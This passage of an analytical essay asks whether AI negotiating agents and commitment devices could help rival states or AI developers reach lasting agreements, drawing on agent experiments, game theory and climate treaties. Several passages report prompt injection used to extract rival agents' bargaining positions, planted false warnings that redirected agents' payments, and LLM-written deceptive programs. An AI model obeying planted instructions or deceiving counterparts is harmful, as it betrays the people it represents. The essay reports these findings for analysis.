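Together, these tests show no clear trend towards more or less cooperation. That weakens one reason for waiting, because more capable agents will not necessarily be more cooperative. Developers could probably train agents to cooperate more, but a company that expects its rivals to use tougher agents may not want a more cooperative one. Cooperation between agents can also be harmful, for example when sellers' agents jointly keep prices high.

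*CoopEval* is more encouraging about rules than about models. In theory, all the mechanisms it tested should support cooperation. Their effectiveness varied greatly when different models played each other, but some remained effective even with strong models. For an agreement between rivals, finding rules that make cooperation worthwhile may be more useful than looking for a naturally generous delegate.

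### Unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar problems

Games with only two choices leave out most of what a negotiator does. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the Concordia contest, in which agents had to recognise chances for mutual gain in situations written in ordinary language. Workers decided whether to strike, friends tried to agree on a pub, and fruit merchants haggled over prices.

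Twenty-five teams entered agents in the 2024 contest. Every agent used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams could change only the surrounding software, such as the agent's memory and how it prepared information for the model. The final test used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. In some, copies of a team's agent formed the majority, and in others the agent was a newcomer among players with different habits.

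On a scale from the worst possible result (0) to the best (1), agents averaged 0.426. Only five did significantly better than a baseline agent that the organisers called rational. Scores tended to be 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several entrants said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, so the entrants may have tuned their agents too closely to those scenarios. Results from a small 2024 model are also weak evidence of the best an agent can do today.

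The scenario in these experiments that most resembles an agreement between rival states has two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. Their elders have to satisfy influential people at home, contribute to the common defence, and follow through on what they agreed. But the villages share an enemy, while two states racing to build advanced AI may each see the other as the main threat, which would make cooperation harder.

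### How often agents reach a deal

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment on negotiation, a competition led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other, making about 120,000 negotiations in total. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, and over a lease and a job offer that each had several terms.

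The overall winner reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations, one of the highest rates in the competition, so most agents failed to reach a deal in about a fifth or more of theirs. The organisers reminded agents in the instructions that they could walk away, which may have made failure more common.

Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth, meaning a friendly and sympathetic manner, closed more deals but got less from each one. In the lease and job negotiations, closing more deals still gave them a higher average result across all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal. Dominant agents got more from the deals they closed, but the two sides together got less.

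In Liang and Xu (2026), *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, agents for buyers and suppliers in a supply chain agreed in 98.9% of negotiations, even though both sides had private information. Delay was a bigger problem than failure to agree. Agents took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in a theoretical benchmark. Liang and Xu treated later deals as worth less, so the delay lost between 21% and 34% of the possible gain. For instance, if value shrinks by 10% with each round, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of an immediate one.

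Agents can exchange three offers in seconds, so this loss matters only if each round takes much longer, for example because a board has to approve every offer. It would matter in talks about pausing AI development if the race continued while the agents negotiated.

The 81% and 98.9% agreement rates come from different tasks and instructions, so they are not evidence that agents became better at reaching deals between 2025 and 2026. Because both experiments assigned the agents to negotiate with each other, they also provide no evidence about whether rivals would agree to start talks.

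### Stronger and weaker delegates

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods for 69 employees, who each had a budget of $100. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded with each other for a week without consulting them. In the run whose deals were carried out, more than 500 items were listed and the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

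The market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, every participant had Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Because the models were assigned at random, differences between their results are unlikely to reflect differences between the participants.

Opus users completed about two more deals on average than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial because half of all items sold for $12 or less. The same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

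The owners did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 and of Haiku deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant perfectly balanced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

A state negotiating a treaty would examine the terms far more closely than somebody selling a used bike. But it could still fail to notice that a stronger delegate would have found a better deal, because that deal never appears in the final text. A party that suspects this may refuse to use delegates, or may insist that both sides use the same model.

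A more capable model does not always win the larger share. In Liang and Xu's experiment, when two models from the same developer swapped the roles of buyer and seller, the division shifted by about 17 percentage points. When the models came from different developers, the shift was between 7 and 18 points, and the developer was a better predictor of which model would gain than general ability was. The most capable Qwen model was the weakest seller against models from other developers.

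The experiments also seem to conflict on how much instructions matter. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its chance of selling an item or on prices, after accounting for those sellers' higher initial asking prices. Vaccaro and colleagues found large effects, but all their agents used the same model, so only the instructions could make a difference. Some instructions may also matter more than others. Liang and Xu found that the strongest influence on the division was how patient the owner told the agent to be, regardless of how much the owner actually lost from delay. If both sides learn to tell their agents to be patient, deals may just take longer.

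### First offers, ignored leverage and planted instructions

Agents also make mistakes that an experienced negotiator would probably avoid. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors and businesses' agents answered them. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran each experiment five times, with models that included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

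When the customers' agents received only the three best matches for each request, some models came close to the best possible result. But agents with several offers usually took the first to arrive, between 60% and 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. GPT-4.1 compared offers more than the other models did, yet in the contractor market it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third only 13%. So a business could gain more by answering quickly than by improving its service.

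When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 was using very little reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they could see. Bansal and colleagues suspect that irrelevant results confused the agents, and that their habit of accepting early offers then reduced the benefit further.

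These errors matter most for the mass bargaining Krier imagines, where nobody would review each deal. In a negotiation between two governments, somebody would probably ask whether the first draft was the best available.

Delegates may also misjudge their own side's position. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied how good each side's alternatives were and how much time pressure it faced. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and models often conceded more from strong positions than from weak ones. Final prices tended to fall at the edges of the bargaining range.

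A deal at the edge of the range is fragile. In the earlier example of A and B, a delegate that won A the full 0.7 would leave B with 0.3, exactly what fighting was worth to B. B would then break the deal if its chances in a fight improved even slightly. A split near the middle would survive more surprises, so a delegate that takes all it can may harm its owner if the agreement has to last.

Opponents can also attack a delegate through the text it reads. One entrant in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition used prompt injection, hiding commands in ordinary messages, to make other agents reveal their bargaining positions. It claimed more value than any other entrant, but its opponents rated the experience among the worst. The overall winner included safeguards against such attacks.

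In Microsoft's market, businesses planted false warnings that their competitors had closed because of food poisoning or were under investigation. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, planted instructions often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Newer models seem to be getting better at resisting this kind of manipulation, though they show no clear trend in cooperation. But these attacks were fixed, and a state trying to learn a rival's limits could keep adapting its messages until one worked.

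### What would bear on rival companies or states

Most of the negotiation experiments stop when the agents agree, or soon after. In *Project Deal*, people did hand over the goods, but the buyers and sellers were colleagues with little reason to cheat each other. Skill at making a deal may not predict willingness to keep it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found that how hard a model bargained was unrelated to how often it cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

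The public-goods games measure restraint, but mostly with points that nobody can spend, and the researchers gave the agents no goal to pursue. A real delegate would have instructions, and if a company told its agent to protect the company's lead, the agent's natural generosity would matter much less than the company's interests. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what agents do when their owners leave the choice to them than of what rivals would use them for.

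A more directly relevant experiment would follow an agreement after the parties sign it. Teams of people could play rival AI developers, with enough real money at stake to make them care. Each team would know privately how far ahead it was, and its delegate would negotiate a joint pause. Over the following rounds, teams could secretly resume development, and inspectors would catch only some of them. One team would gradually grow stronger, as A does in Fearon's model, and would have to decide whether to keep the agreement or break it to get better terms.

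Some groups would negotiate without AI, so the researchers could see whether AI delegates made agreements more common or longer-lasting. Other groups would include a third developer that could refuse to join. The researchers could also change one tool at a time, for example by improving inspections or letting agents read each other's code.

Volunteers who might lose a few hundred dollars would still not behave exactly like governments that fear for their survival. A trial with companies negotiating real contracts would have higher stakes, but it would take years to learn whether the companies kept those contracts. The laboratory version could at least show whether delegates help where people usually fail. If they did, that would be much stronger evidence for waiting than a high rate of agreement over chairs and leases.

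## Binding promises: commitment technology and its dangers

How long a deal lasts depends on what stops the parties from breaking it. No court can force rival states to comply, but a state can still ensure that breaking its word would leave it worse off than keeping it, or would be impossible.

### Deposits, automatic penalties and treaty bots

The simplest such device is a deposit. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a country that missed its target could ignore the penalty without consequence. In *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime* (2012), Jon Hovi and collaborators propose an escrow scheme to fix this. Each country would deposit a large sum when it ratified the treaty and add to it every year until the commitment period began. At the end of that period, countries that had met their targets would get their full deposit back, and the others would lose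 some or all of theirs.

The deposit has to be at least as large as the cost of complying. If a country's emission cuts cost $30 billion, a government that has deposited $40 billion loses a net $10 billion by skipping them, while one that has deposited only $20 billion gains $10 billion.

A smaller deposit can still prevent a conflict. In the earlier example of shifting power, B fought because it expected 0.3 from fighting and at most 0.28 from peace. To guarantee a lasting 60–40 split, A would need to deposit at least 0.18, which is what it could gain by breaking that split once it was stronger. But a deposit of just over 0.02 would prevent the war, because A could then credibly promise B slightly more than the 0.3 it expects from fighting.

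Deposits work less well when the depositor is about to become far more powerful. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a sum that is huge today might be trivial to a country with very advanced AI. Such a country might also wait for its refund before breaking the promise, or take the deposit back by force. They suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

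A self-executing contract imposes the penalty without anyone having to decide to. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres when it detects that their owner has attacked first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a partial precedent. If one participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. European governments used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China disputed its validity. So even an automatic penalty may need governments to carry it out. A fully automatic one would avoid that problem, but a false alarm could do enormous damage.

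The treaty bots that Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggested in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* would go further, because they could enforce terms that require judgement. Bostrom and Shulman think many of these bots would need at least human-level intelligence. To guard against hidden flaws, the less skilled rival could design the bot and let the more skilled rival inspect it, but this works only if the less skilled rival can build a good enough bot.

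A state or company could also publish limits on what its AI will do and train the AI to obey them. Developers already publish model specifications, which describe how they intend a model to behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding a rule that American AI systems must respect other countries' sovereignty. Today such a rule would signal intent more than it would constrain behavior, since users often get models to do things their developers forbade, and anyone who has a model's parameters can cheaply train the limits away. A model that obeys the rule might also help build a successor that doesn't. Making the rule permanent across generations of models would be dangerous in a different way, because developers may need to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong.

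### Cooperation through readable code

Some promises need no penalty, because the other side can read the program that will carry them out. Consider a prisoner's dilemma that A and B play only once:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Without a way to bind themselves, both defect and get 1. Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's before it chooses. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) credits this idea, called program equilibrium, to Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work. A's program could cooperate if B's program is an exact copy of it, and defect otherwise. If both submit this program, both get 3. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

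Cooperation that depends on exact copying is fragile. Two programs designed to cooperate will defect against each other if one contains an extra space or is written in a different programming language. Rivals who write their software separately would almost never produce identical text.

A program called FairBot avoids this by looking for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperating if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, if a logical system can show that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. A proof that both FairBots cooperate would make both cooperate, so such a proof exists, and with enough time to search they find it. The same reasoning leads two programs to defect if each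 cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect. Their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's, but a proof that both defect would make both defect, so they find that proof.

Another approach is to simulate the other program and copy its choice. Two programs that did only this would simulate each other forever. If each cooperates without simulating 5% of the time, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average. The last level cooperates, and every earlier level copies it. Against this program, a player who always defects averages 1.2 points, compared with 3 for cooperating.

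AI can already help with the mathematics. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) works out how every pair from a set of eight short programs would play. People wrote some of the proofs and an AI agent built on Anthropic's models wrote others, using Lean, software that checks each step. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* proposes letting language models read the other side's program and judge what it will do. Such judgements are more practical than proofs but can be wrong.

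In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the competing programs. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, some only maximised the model's own score, and some were deceptive. The deceptive programs recall the Underhanded C Contest. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner consider such games a useful place to study and encourage cooperation.

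In these games, a program's choice is final, but a government could publish a cooperative program and then overrule it. Readable code therefore helps with a commitment problem only if rivals can already verify that the program controls the data centre or the weapon.

### When both sides hurry to commit

The devices that make a promise credible also make a threat credible, so whoever commits first can take most of the benefit of cooperation. In the game above, A could submit a program that defects 60% of the time if B always cooperates, and defects all the time otherwise. B's best reply is to always cooperate, which earns it an average of 1.2 points instead of the 1 it would get by refusing. A then averages 4.2.

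This gives each side a reason to commit before the other does, which produces what some writers on AI call a commitment race. The game of chicken shows the danger. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −1, B gets 1 |
| **A goes straight** | A gets 1, B gets −1 | A gets −10, B gets −10 |

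If B sees A throw its steering wheel out of the window, B will swerve. If both throw out their wheels before looking, they crash.

When neither driver can see the other, committing to go straight by throwing out the wheel is a gamble. In the equilibrium where both drivers commit equally often, each does so 10% of the time, and they crash in 1% of games. But this requires each driver to estimate correctly how often the other commits. If both believe the other commits only 5% of the time, each expects 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points from going straight and −0.05 from swerving, so both commit and are certain to crash.

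Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that greater intelligence would not necessarily solve this problem. Separately trained AI systems might hold different beliefs about whether the other is bluffing, or different standards of fairness. One system might insist on the deal with the largest total benefit while another insists on equal shares. Either standard would favour one side, so the systems would have to bargain over which one to use.

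People show similar differences. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers from Western university students are usually between 42% and 48%, but those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies find that people cooperate less in games with players from other cultures than with players from their own, although the players may simply have distrusted strangers.

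Center on Long-Term Risk concludes that today's developers are better placed to prevent such clashes than their more capable successors will be. Developers don't yet know which standard of fairness would favour them, and this veil of ignorance lets them concentrate on avoiding disaster. That is one reason to settle some rules before commitment technology improves. Another is that training could lock an AI into a bargaining position before anyone notices the problem. The Center acknowledges that capable systems might reason their way to principles they can all accept, but sees no guarantee that they will.

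### Remedies and what they assume

One remedy is a conditional commitment, like a pledge to slow down only if rivals do too. A could promise to swerve if B's program also swerves, provided A can read that program. But A must still decide what to do if B has already committed to going straight. Going straight too would cause a crash, and swerving would reward B for committing first.

A party can avoid both extremes by refusing greedy demands only some of the time. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 points, A thinks 5 each is fair, and B demands 6. If A accepts with probability just under 5/6, B gets slightly less than 5 on average and would have done better to ask for 5. If B sincerely believes 6 is fair, they still reach a deal about five times in six. This works less well if their ideas of fairness are far apart, or if B has committed to its demand regardless of the consequences.

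The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* later reported a potentially fatal flaw in its original argument. It now claims only that its method might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

A safe Pareto improvement is meant to make conflict less harmful without changing who wins the bargaining. Suppose the drivers in the game of chicken are delegates, and their owners agree that each owner will lose 2 points in a collision instead of 10. If each delegate still commits 10% of the time, each owner's average result improves from −0.1 to −0.02. States might similarly agree to suspend trade when a dispute would otherwise have led to war.

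The improvement is safe only if the delegates behave exactly as if a collision still meant a loss of 10. If they respond to the smaller loss, each will commit half the time in the new equilibrium. They will then collide in a quarter of games, and each owner's average payoff will fall to −0.5. The owners must therefore be able to verify how each other's delegates make decisions, and must trust that nobody will return to the original, more damaging conflict. Owners can't be sure of either with current AI models.

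### What a leading state could promise today

Patell and Guest consider a country that might need to reassure its rivals very soon. They ask how the United States, if it seemed likely to gain overwhelming power from AI, could head off a preventive war by showing that it would not use that power to threaten other countries' survival.

Spending money on goodwill would prove little about a government's intentions. In their model, an aggressive government would pay the same amount, because it has even more to gain than a peaceful one if its rivals leave it alone until it is strong. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but it must exceed what an aggressive government would gain from domination. Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be enough. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to retaliate.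 The government's intentions could also change after an election, or as its power grows.

The steps available now are modest. Besides changing model specifications, the United States could require the president to consult Congress before a first strike and reduce the secrecy around weapons developed with AI. The wording of a consultation requirement would matter, because one earlier bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled attack might involve no service members and end sooner. Stronger measures, such as weapons that physically cannot fire first, would need technology that doesn't exist and a willingness to give up sovereignty, which Patell and Guest consider very unlikely today.

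They are more optimistic if rivals are uncertain about the danger. Suppose a rival would lose 100 by being conquered and 30 by starting a war now. It starts a war only if it thinks the chance of conquest is above 30%. If it is 90% sure that AI can provide such dominance, 90% sure that the United States will get there first, and 60% sure that the United States would then attack, it puts the chance of conquest at about 49%. Lowering the 60% figure to 37% would be enough to prevent the war. The rival would also choose peace if that figure stayed at 60% but the first two were 70% each.

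A leading state could therefore offer useful reassurance today, but not a guarantee that it will behave well once nobody can stop it. Its promises are most believable when they cover a short period and concern something inspectors can check, such as a pause in large training runs. Patell and Guest also warn that a country known to be able to bind itself may face pressure to accept unreasonable commitments.

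### When stronger commitment helps

Commitment devices are most useful when the parties have already found acceptable terms and fear only that somebody will break them. Bostrom and Shulman are similarly more confident that AI will help enforce agreements than that it will help parties reach them. Commitment devices are most dangerous when one side can bind itself to a demand before talks begin. They could also help companies maintain a cartel or a dictator stay in power.

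Stronger commitment probably does more good than harm if both sides bind themselves at the same time to terms they have negotiated, and if they can reliably detect a breach. They also need a way to revise those terms together, or a mistake could become permanent. Better technology will not create these conditions by itself. Rivals who intend to wait for it would be wise to agree now that neither will use it to lock in demands before negotiating, although a commitment hidden in an AI's training could be very hard to detect.

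## Climate policy, where better models did not bring agreement

A forecasting tool cannot bind anyone to an agreement. People who expect such tools to help hope that parties who clearly foresee the results of their current policies will change them together. Governments have had good climate forecasts for decades, so climate policy is a long-running test of that hope.

### Accurate models, rising emissions

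*Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, from models published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures later observed. A projection can be wrong because the model misrepresents the climate or because its makers misjudged how much people would emit. After correction for wrong assumptions about emissions and other outside influences, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming.

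Governments in 1992 could not know that the models would turn out so well, so some hesitation was understandable then. But the evidence grew stronger for another thirty years, during which governments reached four main agreements:

| Agreement | What it asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention on Climate Change, 1992 | Cooperation to avoid dangerous warming, with no binding limits on emissions | Every country signed |
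| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Binding limits for industrialised countries | The United States never ratified it |
| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Targets that each country chose for itself | The conference took note of the accord but did not adopt it |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | A pledge from every country, which sets its own level, to help keep warming well below 2°C | Nearly every country joined, but the United States has left |

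The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the 1992 climate convention, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 that the country should not sign a treaty that bound it but not developing countries. President Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998, but the Senate opposed it and his successor rejected it. The senators objected largely to free-riding by competitors, and a better climate model would not have removed that objection.

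The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 and will leave the UN climate convention on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations notices *United States of America* (2025) and *United States of America* (2026). The only other countries outside the agreement are Iran, Libya and Yemen, according to Particle News' *U.S. Formally Exits Paris Climate Agreement for Second Time* (2026).

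Emissions kept rising throughout, though more slowly in recent years. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), on the latest assessment by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), reports that they grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8% a year since 2016. Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024. In 2026, carbon dioxide from fossil fuels will probably fall by 0.4%, to 38.2 billion tonnes, according to the Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). But the conflict with Iran explains part of that fall, and total carbon dioxide emissions, which include deforestation, will probably rise.

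Countries' pledges fall far short of the 1.5°C goal. Emissions in 2035 would be 11% to 15% below their 2025 level if countries kept all their pledges. Warming will now exceed 1.5°C whatever governments do, and even the path with the smallest overshoot requires a 45% cut by 2035. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives UNEP's projections for 2100: 2.8°C under current policies, 2.6°C if countries also keep their pledges, and 2.1°C if they also meet their long-term net-zero targets.

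In November 2026 the annual climate conference, held in Antalya, Türkiye, ended without an overall agreement after almost 50 hours of extra talks. The last draft accepted that the world would pass 1.5°C of warming, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The parties disagreed about money and about whether to mention fossil fuels. Accounts differ on who was to blame. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a small group that blocked any wording on fossil fuels and a larger group that refused a text without such wording. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for threatening to walk out. Neither account attributes the failure to doubts about the temperature forecast.

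The conference did settle 36 narrower items, such as rules for carbon markets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. So countries can still reach agreements through this process, mostly on matters where they give up less.

### Why learning more can shrink an agreement

The economist Scott Barrett offers an explanation of why knowledge was not enough for agreement. In *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998), he treats the problem as a prisoner's dilemma with many players and asks how many of them can sustain a self-enforcing agreement.

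Suppose 100 identical countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 2.6, and each cut gives every country, including the one that makes it, a benefit of 1. A country that cuts alone loses 2.6 − 1 = 1.6, so without a treaty no country cuts. If all 100 cut, each would gain 100 − 2.6 = 97.4.

Now suppose the members of a treaty cut emissions only when doing so leaves them better off as a group. Two members would each get 2 − 2.6 = −0.6, so they would not cut. Three would each get 0.4, so they would. If one of the three left, the other two would stop cutting and it would get nothing, so it stays. In a treaty of four, each member gets 1.4, but a member that left would get 3 without cutting, because the other three would continue. The treaty therefore shrinks to three members, and the other 97 countries free-ride.

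The remaining members could threaten to stop cutting emissions whenever a country leaves. In a treaty with 100 members, a country gains only 1.6 by leaving, and the threat would deter it if believed. But the other 99 would each have to give up 96.4 to carry it out, so the country has little reason to believe them.

The table varies the benefit of each cut and keeps the cost at 2.6.

| Benefit of one cut to each country | Members of a stable treaty | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Gain to each country if all joined |
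|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 97.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.4 | 3 | 47.4 |
| 0.0261 | 100 | 0.01 | No outsiders | 0.01 |

If scientists first estimate the benefit at 0.5 and later research shows that it is 1, each cut brings twice the benefit they expected. But three countries are then enough to make cutting worthwhile, so three of the six members can leave. The gains that all 100 countries could make together rise from 4,740 to 9,740, while the gains they actually make rise only from 284 to 292. Every country can join only when there is almost nothing to gain, as in the last row.

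Barrett concludes that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but that "small" can mean fewer than three or as many as 200, depending on the problem.

The example is simpler than the real world. Countries differ in size and in what they stand to lose, and they can cut emissions by a little more or a little less. The Paris Agreement also has far more than three members. But it lets each member choose its own pledge and has no penalty for missing it, so joining can require very little. In that respect it looks like the broad, shallow agreement the theory would predict. The theory fits the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, less well. Osmani and Tol say the standard model cannot explain its high membership.

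### Alerts that few recipients answer

Better monitoring has also been tested. UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System uses satellites and AI to find large leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and notifies the governments and companies responsible. UNEP (2024) announced that the system had sent 1,200 notifications in two years and that recipients had responded to only 1% of them. A year later the response rate was 12%, and the system had sent more than 3,500 alerts to 33 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings* (2025). The number of alerts has since passed 5,000, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies, which is paying to expand the system.

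A response to an alert may be only a reply. OGN News reports 25 documented cases in ten countries in which somebody acted to reduce a leak. That is one case for every 140 alerts, although several alerts may concern the same leak and some repairs may have gone unrecorded. Atmospheric measurements showed little effect on methane overall.

The alerts carry no penalty, and a company that ignores one has usually not promised anyone that it would fix that leak. They therefore show the effect of information alone, and it would be unfair to conclude from them that verification of an agreement would fail too.

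Free-riding doesn't fully explain the silence either, because an operator that stops a leak can sometimes sell the gas it saves. UNEP's *Knowledge and impact hub* points to technical and institutional gaps, which UNEP is trying to close with workshops and guidance. Yemen, Argentina and Oman now answer nearly every alert, according to Particle News, after UNEP trained about 2,000 engineers, managers and officials in some 40 countries. Yemen does so even though it is not a party to the Paris Agreement.

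An AI inspector could have the same problem. If it reported an undeclared data centre to a government where nobody had the job of responding, the report might sit unread for months. The parties would have to decide beforehand who must act on a report, how quickly, and what happens if they don't.

### Promised technology as a reason to wait

The prospect of a future technology can also lead governments to do less to cut emissions now. Researchers call this mitigation deterrence.

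*The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (McLaren and Markusson, 2020) divides the history of climate targets into five phases, each with its own promises. Around the Rio summit of 1992, the promises were energy efficiency, nuclear power and forests that would absorb more carbon. By Kyoto they included carbon capture and storage (catching carbon dioxide at a power station and burying it). Around Copenhagen, planners combined capture with burning plant matter for energy, and later they added other ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Models and targets changed along with the promises. McLaren and Markusson argue that this made "policy prevarication" possible and left emission cuts "poorly delivered".

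Carbon removal still falls far short of what was promised. Getting back to 1.5°C would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, according to Mail & Guardian. The Global Carbon Budget finds that new removal methods, which exclude planting trees, currently offset less than 30 minutes' worth of fossil emissions a year. At that rate, roughly 2 million tonnes a year, the task would take more than 100,000 years, though the methods may grow quickly.

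It is hard to show that the promises caused the delay. Governments that did not want to cut emissions might have found another excuse, and nobody can observe the same thirty years without the promises. Some waiting may also have been sensible, because a cheaper method is worth waiting for if it is likely enough to arrive.

In a simple example, cutting emissions today would cost a country 10. If the country waits, a promised technology would lower that cost to 2, but if the technology fails, the country must still pay 10. Waiting also causes damage of 5 in either case. If p is the chance that the technology works, the expected cost of waiting is 5 + 2p + 10(1 − p), or 15 − 8p. That is less than the cost of cutting emissions today only if p is above 62.5%.

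But if other countries suffer four-fifths of the damage, waiting costs this country just 11 − 8p, and a 12.5% chance is enough to justify waiting. A government in this position can accept that the technology is unlikely to work and still prefer to wait, because other countries bear most of the risk.

The case for waiting for coordination tools has the same structure. An AI developer that delays an agreement until verification improves would bear some of the danger, but most of it would fall on the public. The developer would therefore be willing to wait on a lower chance of the tools arriving than the public would, even if everyone agreed on what that chance was. That alone is reason for the public to be wary of leaving the decision to developers. McLaren and Markusson, quoted in Ensia, also warn researchers not to treat problems in climate policy "naively and simply as knowledge deficits".

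### What worked for the ozone layer and for solar power

Countries have solved one global problem of this kind, damage to the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to limit the chemicals that cause it, which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. They later tightened the limits to phase out nearly all use of these chemicals, and every UN member has joined the agreement.

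Without good science, nobody would have known there was a problem. But governments signed the protocol while scientists were still debating what had caused the hole over Antarctica, which the models of the time had failed to predict. It helped the treaty that chemical companies could develop substitutes at a bearable cost. The ozone layer protects people from skin cancer, and the United States expected to gain from cutting its own use of the chemicals even if no other country did. Richer countries later helped poorer ones pay for the change.

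Members also agreed to stop trading in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. A trade measure like this can change the result in Barrett's model. A country that leaves a treaty of 100 members saves the 2.6 its cut would cost but loses the benefit of 1 from that cut, so it gains 1.6. If the lost trade would cost it more than 1.6, it stays. A fairly small penalty would then hold together an agreement worth 97.4 to each member.

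The penalty depends on how many countries have already joined. If an outsider loses 0.02 for each member that cuts off trade with it, outsiders have enough reason to join only once there are more than 80 members. With fewer, the treaty would collapse in the usual way unless something else held it together. Members must also be willing to restrict trade even though they lose from it too.

Climate policy has also had partial success. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement, forecasters expected warming of 3°C to 3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, which reproduces UNEP's findings. The projection under current policies is now 2.8°C. UNEP also sees evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. But it is unclear how much the agreement contributed to the improvement, because domestic politics, concern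 about air pollution or cheaper technology might have led to the same policies.

The progress is also easy to lose. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected warming of 2.3°C to 2.5°C if countries fully delivered their pledges. A year later, the projection was 2.6°C. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) attributes the change to the American withdrawal and to higher estimates of past emissions. One large country's exit can therefore cancel a noticeable part of what many others have pledged.

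Cheaper clean energy probably did more than any forecast to change what countries want. In the example, if the cost of a cut falls from 2.6 to 0.9, each country gains 0.1 from cutting alone, so no treaty is necessary. A smaller fall, to 1.5, does not help, because only two countries would keep a treaty, fewer than at 2.6. But real costs vary from project to project, so a fall in price usually makes at least some cuts worthwhile immediately.

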